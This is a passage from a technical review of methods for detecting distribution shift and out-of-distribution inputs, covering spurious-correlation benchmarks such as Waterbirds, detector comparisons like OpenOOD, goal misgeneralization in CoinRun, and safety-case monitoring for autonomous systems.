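Detectron's biggest advantage was on Camelyon17 with ten images. With the same number of images on CIFAR-10.1, its advantage was within the margin of error. All three shifts lowered accuracy, so these results show that the test is sensitive but don't show whether it avoids false alarms when a change is harmless. Ginsberg and colleagues add that it can miss a harmful shift if the type of classifier allows too few alternative rules.

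Unlike DivDis, Detectron needs no labels from the new environment. However, it must train new classifiers for each batch, which took about two minutes for five CIFAR-10 networks on one graphics processor.

### The coin at the end of the level

The simple video game CoinRun shows what such an alarm would have to detect in a reinforcement learning agent. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game as a test for such agents. The agent starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and gets a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right, so "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" describe the same behaviour in training.

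*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin to random places after training. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

| Event | Reward under "get the coin" | Reward under "reach the end" |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the agent reaches the coin at the end | 1 | 1 |
| New level: the agent touches a coin halfway | 1 | 0 |
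| New level: the agent reaches the end without the coin | 0 | 1 |

The failure can be hard to see from the number of coins collected. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran straight past coins that weren't in its way, so it probably collected most of its coins in passing.

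The game generates its levels automatically, so even an ordinary level has an arrangement of obstacles the agent has never seen. An alarm for unseen combinations would go off constantly. A useful alarm would have to ignore the obstacles and react when the coin is away from the end wall. It would also have to react early, because by the time the agent reaches the wall, it has already passed the coin.

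In principle, two reward predictors trained in the style of D-BAT, one tracking the coin and the other the wall, could provide this alarm. Training them would require unlabelled frames in which the coin and the wall are apart. Developers who have such levels may do better to train the agent on them. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. The alarm is more valuable when nobody thought to move the coin, but then the first frames that separate coin and wall come from the new environment, after the agent has begun to act there.

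### Which feature a model learns

Experiments with language models in 2026 tested which of two perfectly correlated features a classifier learns. In one, all the code in the training passages was in Spanish and all the ordinary prose was in English. The classifiers were meant to recognise code, but when tested on Spanish prose and English code, they classified by language.

The experiments covered 663 pairs drawn from 37 features of text. A single "strength" for each feature correctly predicted which one would win in 92.4% of pairs when the experimenter retrained the whole model, Qwen3-1.7B, and in 96.5% with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal values. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest features. The experimenter used AI tools for much of the work and thinks that, more likely than not, at least one of the conclusions is wrong.

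If the main result holds, two models trained in the ordinary way would usually learn the same strong feature, so comparing them would reveal little about a weak one such as lying. Naming the intended feature in the instructions usually moved the retrained models towards it, but barely affected the probes. Two models trained with different instructions might therefore disagree about passages that have one feature but not the other, even if they were trained without any unlabelled data from the new environment.

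## Why do detectors miss new objects in familiar surroundings?

If a classifier has learned the background instead of the object, any detector that uses its outputs or features also relies on the background. Suppose a network trained to sort the Waterbirds pictures into waterbirds and landbirds is given a picture of a boat on a lake. The detector should flag the boat as a new object. But most of the picture is water, which usually appeared with waterbirds in training, so the network may label the boat a waterbird with high confidence.

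### How the background gets into the score

Ming and colleagues describe every picture as a combination of two kinds of feature:

x = τ(z_inv, z_e)

The invariant features z_inv, such as beaks and claws, define the label. The environmental features z_e, such as the water, depend on the place. The function τ turns both into pixels. The invariant features of an OOD input belong to none of the training classes. Ming and colleagues call the input spurious if its environmental features are familiar, as with the boat on water. A cat indoors is non-spurious because both the animal and the surroundings are new.

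A small example shows how a correlation in the training data affects the detection score. Suppose the network adds up log-odds for "waterbird". A waterbird's body contributes 3, a boat contributes 0, and a water background contributes ln(r / (1 − r)), where r is again the share of training birds that appear on their matching background. A land background contributes the same amount with a minus sign. At r = 0.9, water adds 2.2 and land subtracts 2.2.

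| Picture | Log-odds, r = 0.9 | Largest probability, r = 0.9 | Largest probability, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 3 + 2.2 = 5.2 | 99% | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 3 − 2.2 = 0.8 | 69% | 95% |
| Boat on water | 0 + 2.2 = 2.2 | 90% | 50% |

At r = 0.9, the detector scores the boat as more familiar than a real waterbird on land. One training picture in ten has a mismatched background, so to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the detector must lower its threshold to a score of 69%, and it then accepts the boat too. At r = 0.5, the background doesn't affect the score, and the detector flags the boat easily.

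### The Waterbirds experiments

Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks at three values of r and scored inputs with the energy score. Their spurious OOD inputs were photographs of land and water without birds, and their non-spurious ones came from SVHN and two sets of scene photographs, LSUN and iSUN. The table gives FPR95.

| OOD images | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
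| Non-spurious, average of three sets | 19.2% | 37.4% | 51.3% |

The networks labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds, so they were using the background. This was hard to see from their accuracy on familiar pictures, which was still 94.7% at r = 0.9.

The rise in the first row is less certain than it looks, because the figures varied by about 12 points between runs. The trend was clearer in an experiment with digits on coloured backgrounds, where the FPR95 on spurious OOD inputs rose from 5.4% at the weakest correlation to 30.5% at the strongest.

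In the r = 0.5 column, the background is uncorrelated with the bird, so there is no spurious correlation to learn, yet the detector accepted 60% of the birdless scenes. A shared background therefore makes detection harder even without a correlation, and a correlation makes it harder still.

Changing the detector helped much more with one kind of input than the other. The next table gives FPR95 for Waterbirds at r = 0.7 and for CelebA, where the task was to recognise grey hair. In the CelebA training set, about 83% of the grey-haired people were men, and the spurious OOD inputs were bald men.

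| Detector | Waterbirds, spurious | Waterbirds, non-spurious | CelebA, spurious | CelebA, non-spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 74.7% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 22.6% |
| ODIN | 77.3% | 34.1% | 81.1% | 11.5% |
| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4% | 0.8% | 78.8% | 2.3% |
| Gram | 58.3% | 0.7% | 81.2% | 3.1% |

The Mahalanobis and Gram detectors, which use internal features, performed almost perfectly on non-spurious OOD inputs, such as house numbers and unrelated scenes, but accepted most of the spurious ones. Testing only on non-spurious inputs would have hidden this failure.

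### Why domain generalisation didn't help

In tests by Ming and colleagues on Waterbirds at r = 0.7, five domain generalisation methods did not clearly improve the detection of spurious OOD inputs. These methods train a classifier on several environments so that it will work in new ones. They were plausible candidates because a classifier that ignores the background shouldn't mistake a boat for a bird. The FPR95 on spurious OOD inputs was between 70.8% and 73.8%, compared with 74.2% for ordinary training, and these differences are far smaller than the variation between runs.

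Ming and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a simplified case in which all features are Gaussian. Suppose that in one environment, environmental feature A averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, while a second environmental feature, B, averages 0 for both. In another environment, A and B swap roles. The sum A + B is then equally informative in both environments, so a classifier that relies on it looks invariant. But the sum would mislead the classifier in a third environment where A averages −1 for waterbirds. Such a shortcut always exists if the environments' average features are linearly independent and there are no more environments than environmental features.

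If an input carries no evidence for either class, the classifier's answer depends only on the shortcut:

P(waterbird | x) = σ(2βs + ln(η / (1 − η)))

Here σ is the logistic function, s is the value of the shortcut, β measures how informative the shortcut is, and η is the share of waterbirds in training. With β = 1, η = ½ and a variance of 1, s averages 1 for waterbirds. A boat on an average waterbird background then gets an 88% probability of being a waterbird, and a boat on a background with s = 2.3 gets 99%. For any confidence level below 100%, there is a background that produces it. The theorem proves that such inputs exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

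Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a more practical explanation. In Ming and colleagues' experiments the environments were the backgrounds themselves, so one contained only water and the other only land. This undermines the methods in different ways:

- Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment. If no background appears in both environments, good predictions in one place no limit on what the model does in the other. The method needs environments that pair birds with backgrounds differently, such as r = 0.9 and r = 0.6.
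- Domain-adversarial training removes whatever reveals the environment. Since most waterbirds are in the water environment, this also removes information about the bird.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on the worst-performing group. If the groups are backgrounds, reweighting them changes the amount of water in the training data, but each background still comes with the same mix of birds.

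The last method had the lowest error of the five on both Waterbirds and CelebA, but only by a small margin.

### Training with a known nuisance

Zhang and Ranganath call the background a nuisance variable and distinguish two ways it can harm detection. Detectors that use a classifier's output got worse as the correlation increased, which suggests that the output depended on the background. The Mahalanobis distance on the last features performed poorly at every correlation strength, probably because many features describe the background, which looks normal in the boat picture, and relatively few describe the object.

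For output-based detectors, they weight each training example by

p(y) / p(y | z)

where y is the label and z the nuisance. At r = 0.9, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a waterbird on land gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The shares of 45% and 5% both become 25%, so all four pairings count equally and the background no longer predicts the bird.

For feature-based detectors, one method adds a penalty on the mutual information between the background and the features and label taken together. The penalty must apply to the reweighted data because, in the original data, features that identify the bird also carry information about the background. Removing all information about the background there would also remove information needed to identify the bird.

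In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments on Waterbirds at r = 0.7, reweighting raised the AUROC of the energy score on spurious OOD inputs from 82.1% to 86.9%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points over four runs, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Ming and colleagues' best result with domain generalisation was 82.9%. The penalty generally helped the Mahalanobis distance, but not on coloured digits, and the results on CelebA at the highest correlation varied too much to tell whether it helped.

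The method requires someone to know what the nuisance is, but it doesn't always require labels. On Waterbirds, using the outer border of each picture as a stand-in for the background worked about as well as using labels. The penalty takes a lot of computation because a second model has to be updated after every training step. It also removed only some of the background information from the features.

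### Alarms for familiar objects

A detector that responds to surroundings can also make the opposite error, flagging a known object in changed conditions. To measure this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a set of 31,807 photographs from 637 classes absent from standard ImageNet. The photographs come from the larger collection that ImageNet was drawn from, so they look much like the training data and differ mainly in what they show. Yang and colleagues removed ambiguous classes by hand, such as violas, which are nearly impossible to tell from violins, a training class.

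They then compared these new objects with known objects in an unfamiliar style. An AUROC above 50% means the detector usually rates the new object as more unusual than the known one. The table shows average results across 13 convolutional networks.

| Detector | New classes against ordinary photos of known classes | Against artistic renditions of known classes | Against sketches of known classes |
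|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

The nearest-neighbour detector rated a sketch of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of a new one about 74% of the time. To test whether this was simply because sketches look very different from photographs, Yang and colleagues used a separate network to match artistic renditions and new objects for their visual distance from ImageNet. ViM and the energy score still detected the renditions better than the new objects.

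Small changes to a photograph can also have a large effect. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier was still 98% confident that it was an ostrich. ViM rated the original as more familiar than over 99% of the new-class photographs, but rated the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6% of them.

Detectors applied to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so have no familiar data, should perform at chance. They did so on the new classes, but they rated blurred images as unusual and noisy ones as familiar. At least part of the response to image quality therefore comes from the network's structure and the pixels, not from training.

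Whether a detector is wrong to flag a sketch depends on what the detector is for. If the user wants to catch the classifier's wrong answers, it is right to flag a sketch that the classifier mislabels. By that standard, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 76.8% on sketches and new objects together, and it outperformed the other detectors on every test set.

### The Invisible Gorilla effect

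In these tests the new object or style usually takes up much of the picture. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies smaller intrusions, such as ink marks on photographs of skin. Its title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the game.

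Anthony and colleagues found that, among artefacts that are hard to detect, those more similar to the features a model uses for classification were easier to detect, contrary to what one might expect. For example, with a network trained to classify reddish skin lesions, red ink was easier to detect than green, purple or black ink.

The table groups the 40 tested detectors by type and gives each group's average drop in AUROC, in percentage points, when ink marks and colour charts differed in colour from the lesions.

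| Type of detector | Average drop | Standard deviation within the type |
|---|---|---|
| Features from hidden layers | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Output or last features | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Special training of the classifier | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Separate model | 6.8 | 7.7 |

Several feature-based detectors kept AUROCs above 90% on the colour charts even for the harder colours, while many output-based detectors scored around 60% whatever the colour. Output-based detectors are therefore not the better choice, even though their performance dropped less.

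Two controls suggest that the effect isn't due to chance features of the photographs. In the first, digitally recolouring the same charts also changed how well most detectors found them. In the second, the networks had to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart is bright. The artefact was a square covering 1% of the image, and changing it from bright to dark lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by 6.3% on average. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones.

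One explanation is that detectors such as the Mahalanobis distance give little weight to directions in which the training data already varied a lot. In a network trained on skin lesions, the directions most sensitive to ink colour tended to have high variance (rank correlation 0.47). Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions, identified from the colour charts, narrowed the gap between ink colours for several detectors. Varying the colours during training did not reliably help, and strong variation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

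The missed marks lowered accuracy by about 20 points on pictures with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink.

### SPROD

The remaining methods are meant to reduce the influence of environmental features without needing a list of them in advance. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPROD, which keeps the environmental features but gives unusual pairings of object and surroundings their own reference points.

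1. Take features from a pretrained network, scale each vector to length 1 and average the vectors of each class. These averages are the first prototypes.
2. Assign every training image to the nearest prototype. Images that end up in the wrong class probably share a background with that class, so they get a prototype of their own.
3. Within each class, reassign the images to the nearest of its prototypes and recalculate the averages.
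4. Score a new image by its distance to the nearest prototype.

Suppose two numbers describe each picture. The first is 1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 for a boat, and the second is 2 for a water background and −2 for a land background. At r = 0.9, the average waterbird is at (1, 1.6) and the average landbird is at (−1, −1.6). A waterbird on land is at (1, −2), which is closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird, so step 2 gives such pictures a separate prototype.

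| Picture | Distance to nearest of two prototypes | Distance to nearest of four |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.4 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.04 | 0 |
| Boat on water | 1.08 | 1 |

The boat hardly moves. Detection improves because the mismatched birds no longer force the threshold up to 2.04.

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other detectors on five kinds of spurious OOD input. UrbanCars pairs city and country cars with matching backgrounds and objects. Animals MetaCoCo shows 26 kinds of animal against eight kinds of background. In the last row, the OOD images show things that networks misclassify as an ImageNet class, such as a bird feeder without a bird.

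| Familiar data | AUROC, SPROD | AUROC, best other | FPR95, SPROD | FPR95, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.8% | 98.6% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| CelebA | 61.6% | 57.8% | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| UrbanCars | 97.4% | 91.8% | 19.0% | 39.0% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 82.1% | 81.9% | 70.1% | 79.9% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 85.3% | 85.2% | 58.0% | 52.6% |

SPROD beat the other detectors most clearly on UrbanCars. It was the best detector or close to it on every dataset, while the others did well on some and badly on others. Every method in the comparison failed on images of bald men.

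The Waterbirds result looks surprisingly good compared with the 58% to 77% that Ming and colleagues reported. Plain nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of only 4.8%, so SPROD's prototypes can't be the main reason. The more likely reason is that Zohrabi and colleagues used a pretrained network without training it further on Waterbirds. When they trained it further, detection generally got worse, especially for feature-based methods. This fits the idea that much of the harm to detection happens while the network learns the bird task.

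### Stylist

Stylist, introduced in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2023), discards the features whose distributions differ most between environments. It needs training data sorted into environments. For each feature, it computes the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far one histogram would have to move to match the other) between every two environments, then drops the features with the highest average distances.

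The tests measured how well detectors found new objects in styles that were also new, so a detector had to ignore the style. The table gives AUROC for a nearest-neighbour detector.

| Data | All features | After Stylist |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of buildings, new continent | 59.0% | 60.3% |
| Everyday objects, new style of picture | 50.6% | 50.8% |
| Objects pasted onto landscapes, strong spurious correlation | 79.8% | 85.1% |

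The largest gain on any test was 8 points, but it only raised a detector from 41.9% to 49.9%, which is chance level. Smeu and colleagues also tried discarding different numbers of features and reported the best result, but a user couldn't choose the best number without labelled examples of novelty. With features from CLIP, a stronger pretrained model, the gain on the pasted objects shrank from 5.3 points to 0.4.

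Because Stylist examines one feature at a time, it can miss the feature behind a broken correlation. If r is 0.9 in one Waterbirds environment and 0.1 in the other, half the pictures in each show water. The background feature would therefore score zero, and Stylist would keep it.

### Deceptive risk minimisation

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses no environment labels, only the order in which the data arrived. The method trains features that make this sequence look as if every example came from the same distribution.

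It measures success with a shift detector called a conformal martingale. At each step the detector finds how far the new example is from its nearest neighbour so far and ranks that distance among those of the earlier examples. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The detector places imaginary bets against this, starting with a capital of 1, and its capital grows when the ranks become predictable. As long as the data all come from one distribution, the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding 100, so an alarm set at that level has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The training loss is

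(average task loss) + λ · (average capital of the detector)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. A network can lower this loss by dropping features that drift over time, as long as the task doesn't need them.

In one simulation, a robot learned to copy human demonstrations while the colours of a table and a bowl changed slightly after each third of the data. The detector found strong evidence of these changes in the raw images and in the features of an ordinarily trained network, but not in features trained to hide them. The robot using those features later coped with much larger colour changes. The experiments measured how well the trained models performed in new conditions, so they don't show whether such features help to detect new objects.

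### What the discarded features could have revealed

Majumdar's method shows the drawback of these remedies, because it trains features specifically to hide a change of environment from a detector. Someone who later ran the same detector on those features would be unlikely to notice a new table colour. That's fine for moving a bowl, but it's a problem if the new colour means that the robot is now in another building, where other things have changed too.

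The same applies to the birds. If a network's features described only the bird, a boat on water would stand out, and a duck in a kitchen would correctly be classified as a duck. But the features would contain no information about the kitchen. They also couldn't show that r had fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, because detecting that change requires a monitor that records birds and backgrounds together.

Existing results hardly test whether training a network to ignore backgrounds makes it miss new surroundings. Zhang and Ranganath report that their training mostly kept or improved detection when both the objects and the surroundings were new. For Waterbirds, though, those inputs were house numbers, which a detector can recognise as new without any information about backgrounds. A proper test would use images of known birds in places absent from training. The result isn't obvious, because a network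 that learns to ignore the difference between land and water won't necessarily ignore a new setting such as a kitchen.

A user who wants to detect both new objects and new conditions could run two monitors, one on features that exclude the background and one on all the features. An alarm from the first would suggest a new object, and an alarm from only the second would suggest familiar objects in new conditions. Using two monitors also produces more false alarms. If each flags 5% of familiar inputs, together they could flag up to 10%.

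## Which detectors do best when tested alike?

A detector's results depend so heavily on the network used that results from separate papers can't be ranked against each other. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) ran the same detectors on two ImageNet classifiers, the transformer Swin-B and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B. The table gives the average AUROC over five OOD datasets. GradNorm scores an image by the gradients of the network's last layer, and SCALE rescales the image's features before computing the energy score.

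| Detector | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.8% | 74.3% |
| Energy | 62.5% | 87.3% |
| GradNorm | 82.2% | 39.6% |
| SCALE | 28.5% | 88.1% |

Of the four detectors, SCALE was the best on ConvNeXt-B and by far the worst on Swin-B, where it usually scored OOD images as more familiar than ImageNet photographs. Results from only one of these networks would be very misleading about how well SCALE works.

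Papers also differ in their test data. Zhang and colleagues tabulated the datasets used in more than a hundred recent papers and found no consistent pattern. Some researchers also tuned their detectors on images from the OOD test sets, which makes their results too optimistic. Liang and colleagues did this with ODIN, and Lee and colleagues did it with the Mahalanobis detector.

### OpenOOD v1.5

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) attempted to test nearly 40 methods alike. Its four benchmarks use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet as the familiar data. On the three smaller benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained three separate networks for each method and averaged the results. The table gives AUROC for the softmax baseline, two versions of the Mahalanobis detector and the Gram method.

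| Familiar data and test | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis, last features | Mahalanobis, several layers | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 84.2% | 60.4% | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 89.7% | 73.9% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3% | 58.7% | 46.3% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8% | 69.4% | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3% | 61.9% | 54.3% | 67.7% |
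| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1% | 74.7% | 69.3% | 71.2% |
| ImageNet, near | 76.0% | 55.4% | 49.7% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet, far | 85.2% | 74.3% | 67.5% | 79.7% |

The softmax baseline, the oldest and simplest method, scored best in every row. By contrast, Lee and colleagues originally reported an AUROC of 99.1% for the multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector on a far test, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 89.9% for the softmax baseline.

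Sastry and Oore had reported an average FPR95 of 4.3% for the Gram method on 24 far combinations. A detector with that FPR95 rates 95% of familiar images as more familiar than 95.7% of the OOD images, so its AUROC must be at least 0.95 × 0.957 ≈ 91%, well above anything in the last column. The poor near-OOD results are less surprising, since the Gram method had already lost to the softmax baseline in Sastry and Oore's own near tests.

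Part of the gap comes from the test images. Zhang and colleagues left out the shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet photographs because resizing leaves artefacts that make detection trivial. Most of Sastry and Oore's comparisons used such photographs. The far sets for CIFAR also include textures and scenes, which neither original paper relied on.

No other detector did best on every benchmark either. ASH, which removes many of a network's activations before scoring, had the best far-OOD result on ImageNet, at 95.7%, but reached only 78.5% on CIFAR-10. On near OOD, nearest-neighbour distance scored higher than the softmax baseline for CIFAR-10 (90.6% to 88.0%) but lower for ImageNet (71.1% to 76.0%).

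Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes to the in-distribution test images. On ImageNet, this lowered most detectors' near-OOD AUROC by more than 10 points, because the detectors tended to flag known objects in unfamiliar styles as out-of-distribution.

### How training changes the ranking

The Gram method did much better in a later comparison. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. Some recipes distorted or mixed the training images, some used adversarial images, and some trained for longer. For each network, the paper ranked the detectors by average AUROC over eight OOD datasets. SCALE had the best average rank, at 5.2, and the Gram method came second, at 6.5.

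Differences in code may explain part of the turnaround. Krumpl and colleagues used a modified version of OpenOOD because its Gram detector follows the official implementation and uses intermediate layers, so the low scores in *OpenOOD v1.5* may partly reflect its own implementation of the detector. The test data probably helped too, since only two of the eight datasets were near OOD and the rest included handwritten digits and artificial images, the kind of plainly different input that the Gram method handles well.

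Krumpl and colleagues found that detection improved with classifier accuracy (rank correlation 0.38) only among networks less accurate than the original ResNet-50, which gets 76.2% of ImageNet images right. Above that level, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08), although researchers have often assumed that a more accurate classifier makes a better basis for detection. The decline is too weak to show that accuracy itself does harm, but some training recipes clearly do. MixUp and CutMix, which train on blends of two images, compress the features and narrow the spread of the largest logits, so familiar and OOD images overlap more.

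Krumpl and colleagues then split the variation in AUROC by cause. The type of OOD data accounted for 34% of it. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21%, far more than the choice of either one alone. SCALE, ASH and ReAct (which clips unusually strong activations) performed best or nearly best with the original training recipe, probably because they were developed on networks trained that way. The Gram method was more stable, losing an average of only 1.7 points when the recipe changed.

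A detector that ranks high may still be unsuitable for some purposes. The next table gives typical AUROC values across the networks and types of OOD data. The last column shows how well each score separates familiar images the classifier got right from those it got wrong.

| Detector | OOD against correctly classified images | OOD against misclassified images | Correct against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
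| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| Gram | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

The Gram score doesn't measure whether the classifier is right about a familiar image. This doesn't matter for finding unfamiliar inputs, but the softmax baseline is better for catching wrong answers of any kind.

Krumpl and colleagues tuned the detectors on separate images that included OOD examples. They restricted the main study to ResNet-50, but a top-ranked detector can do badly on another architecture, as SCALE did on Swin-B.

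### Choosing a detector from the network's features

If detector rankings depend on the network, they might be predictable from it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this with a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a vision transformer, using three training methods and four sets of familiar data, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the familiar data in CLIP's features. SVHN was mid for the CIFAR networks and far for the Tiny ImageNet ones.

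The comparison used two scores, AURC and AUGRC, instead of AUROC. Both reflect how many wrong answers remain among the inputs a detector accepts, averaged over all thresholds.

1. Rank all the detectors separately for each dataset and training setup.
2. Apply the Friedman test, whose null hypothesis is that all detectors have the same average rank.
3. If the test rejects this, compare every pair of detectors with Conover's test at the 5% level.
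4. Report the groups of detectors that the tests can't distinguish from the winner or from each other.

This avoids naming one detector the best when its lead is tiny. The pairwise tests do not correct for the number of pairs, so some detectors may have been excluded from the top group by chance. A correction could add detectors to the top groups but not remove any.

| Network and task | Leading kind of score |
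|---|---|
| Both networks, errors on familiar images | Class probabilities |
| Convolutional, near OOD | Margins between classes |
| Convolutional, larger shifts | Geometry of the features becomes more competitive |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | Residuals and reconstruction errors |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then took eight measurements of each trained network, such as how tightly its classes cluster, and used them to shortlist detectors likely to perform well. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to another architecture, ResNet-18, without using any OOD data from the new network. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best detector overall was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap between the strongest single detector, used everywhere, and the best detector overall.

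This is promising, but the comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the best detector on the list, and a longer list is more likely to contain a good one. A user without OOD data would still have to guess which detector is best.

### Contaminated test sets

A benchmark can mislead even when every detector faces the same test. Suppose that a share c of the supposedly OOD images actually show familiar classes and look just like the familiar images. A perfect detector accepts 95% of these, and ranks them at random against other familiar images, so

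FPR95 = 0.95c

AUROC = 1 − c/2

If 10% of the images in the OOD test set are mislabelled and actually show in-distribution classes, a perfect detector has an FPR95 of 9.5% and an AUROC of 95%. A worse detector can score better if the mislabelled images come from a different source than the in-distribution data. For example, a detector that reacts to the unfamiliar style might flag all of the mislabelled images but miss 2% of the real OOD images, which gives it an FPR95 of only 0.9 × 2% = 1.8%. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 images from the Places365 scenes because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

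Training data can also cause contamination. In the first version of OpenOOD, the outliers used for training shared classes with the OOD test images, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Pretraining on a huge image collection carries a similar risk, because the network may already have seen the "new" classes. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this by using only networks trained on ImageNet.

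ImageNet-O, by contrast, is biased against the softmax baseline, because its creators selected images that fool that detector on a ResNet-50. The bias may extend to similar scores, which could partly explain why the energy score did so badly on ImageNet-O in the tests of ViM.

### Held-out classes that overlap the familiar data

Another common test holds out one class of a dataset. For example, the detector learns from nine CIFAR-10 classes without labels and then has to flag the tenth. In this seemingly demanding near-OOD test, the held-out class may lie in the middle of the others. Cats, for instance, look much like dogs or deer. If cats are held out, a detector that measures distance from the training data could rate them as more normal than an oddly lit airplane, which belongs to a familiar class but may look like nothing else in the training set.

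Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, measured this overlap as class leakage. For each image i, they find its k nearest neighbours and calculate

ℓ(i) = (number of neighbours from a different class) / k

The average of ℓ over all images is 0 if every neighbourhood contains a single class. It would be about 0.9 if neighbours were drawn at random from ten equally large classes.

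Each class was held out in turn to test three simple detectors: nearest-neighbour distance, an isolation forest and a method based on local density. Images were compared by their pixels and by codes from a variational autoencoder. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. "Inverted" is the share of tests with an AUROC below 50%. "Unstable direction" is the share of held-out classes whose ranking either runs opposite to the more common direction or is close to chance.

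| Data | Leakage | Inverted | Unstable direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, codes | 0.23 | 23% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, codes | 0.79 | 50% | 50% |
| Imagenette, pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 63% |
| Imagenette, codes | 0.84 | 50% | 63% |

On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, about half the held-out classes scored as more normal than the familiar data. Reversing the score would improve results for those classes but worsen them for the others, and a user can't know in advance which kind of novelty will appear. A good average on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a detector can detect novelty in general.

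Leakage doesn't fully explain the inversions, which rose from 3% to 23% between the two versions of Fashion-MNIST even though leakage was almost the same. These results come from pixels and autoencoder codes. Features from a trained classifier usually separate classes much better, so the problem may be smaller with them.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a fault that this index misses, found in a benchmark for a deployed document detector. The data used to fit the detector included the supposedly new classes, so the detector learned them as normal and couldn't flag them. These classes formed separate clusters, so leakage between neighbours was low and a classifier with labels could separate them almost perfectly. If such a classifier does much better than the detector, the test classes may have been included in the fitting data.

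### Detectors in a safety argument

We can learn little from a benchmark about what happens once a detector is part of a working machine. Hodge and colleagues divide an autonomous system into four stages: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Learned models often handle understanding, such as recognising a traffic sign, and sometimes deciding. The OOD detector runs alongside them as a monitor.

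The operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the developers claim the system is safe, defines the monitor's job. This domain differs from the training distribution. A car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign has left its domain, and the safety claims no longer apply. A rare European sign is within the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples for the network to learn it. Even with adequate data, a network can fail to learn a sign because of how it was trained. The right response to the same alarm could therefore be to keep the car out of a region, collect more pictures or change the training.

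Developers need to decide before deployment how the system will respond to an alarm. Hodge and colleagues call for an update strategy that specifies what to do immediately, how to assess the alarm's impact and how to correct the underlying problem. For example, a car might slow down and stop, and engineers might later check whether a dirty camera or a new kind of road caused the alarm. The system should also log any breach of its safety requirements, because a breach can invalidate the argument that the system is safe.

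That argument is called a safety case, a documented chain of reasoning and evidence that someone must approve before deployment. In outline, the developers need to

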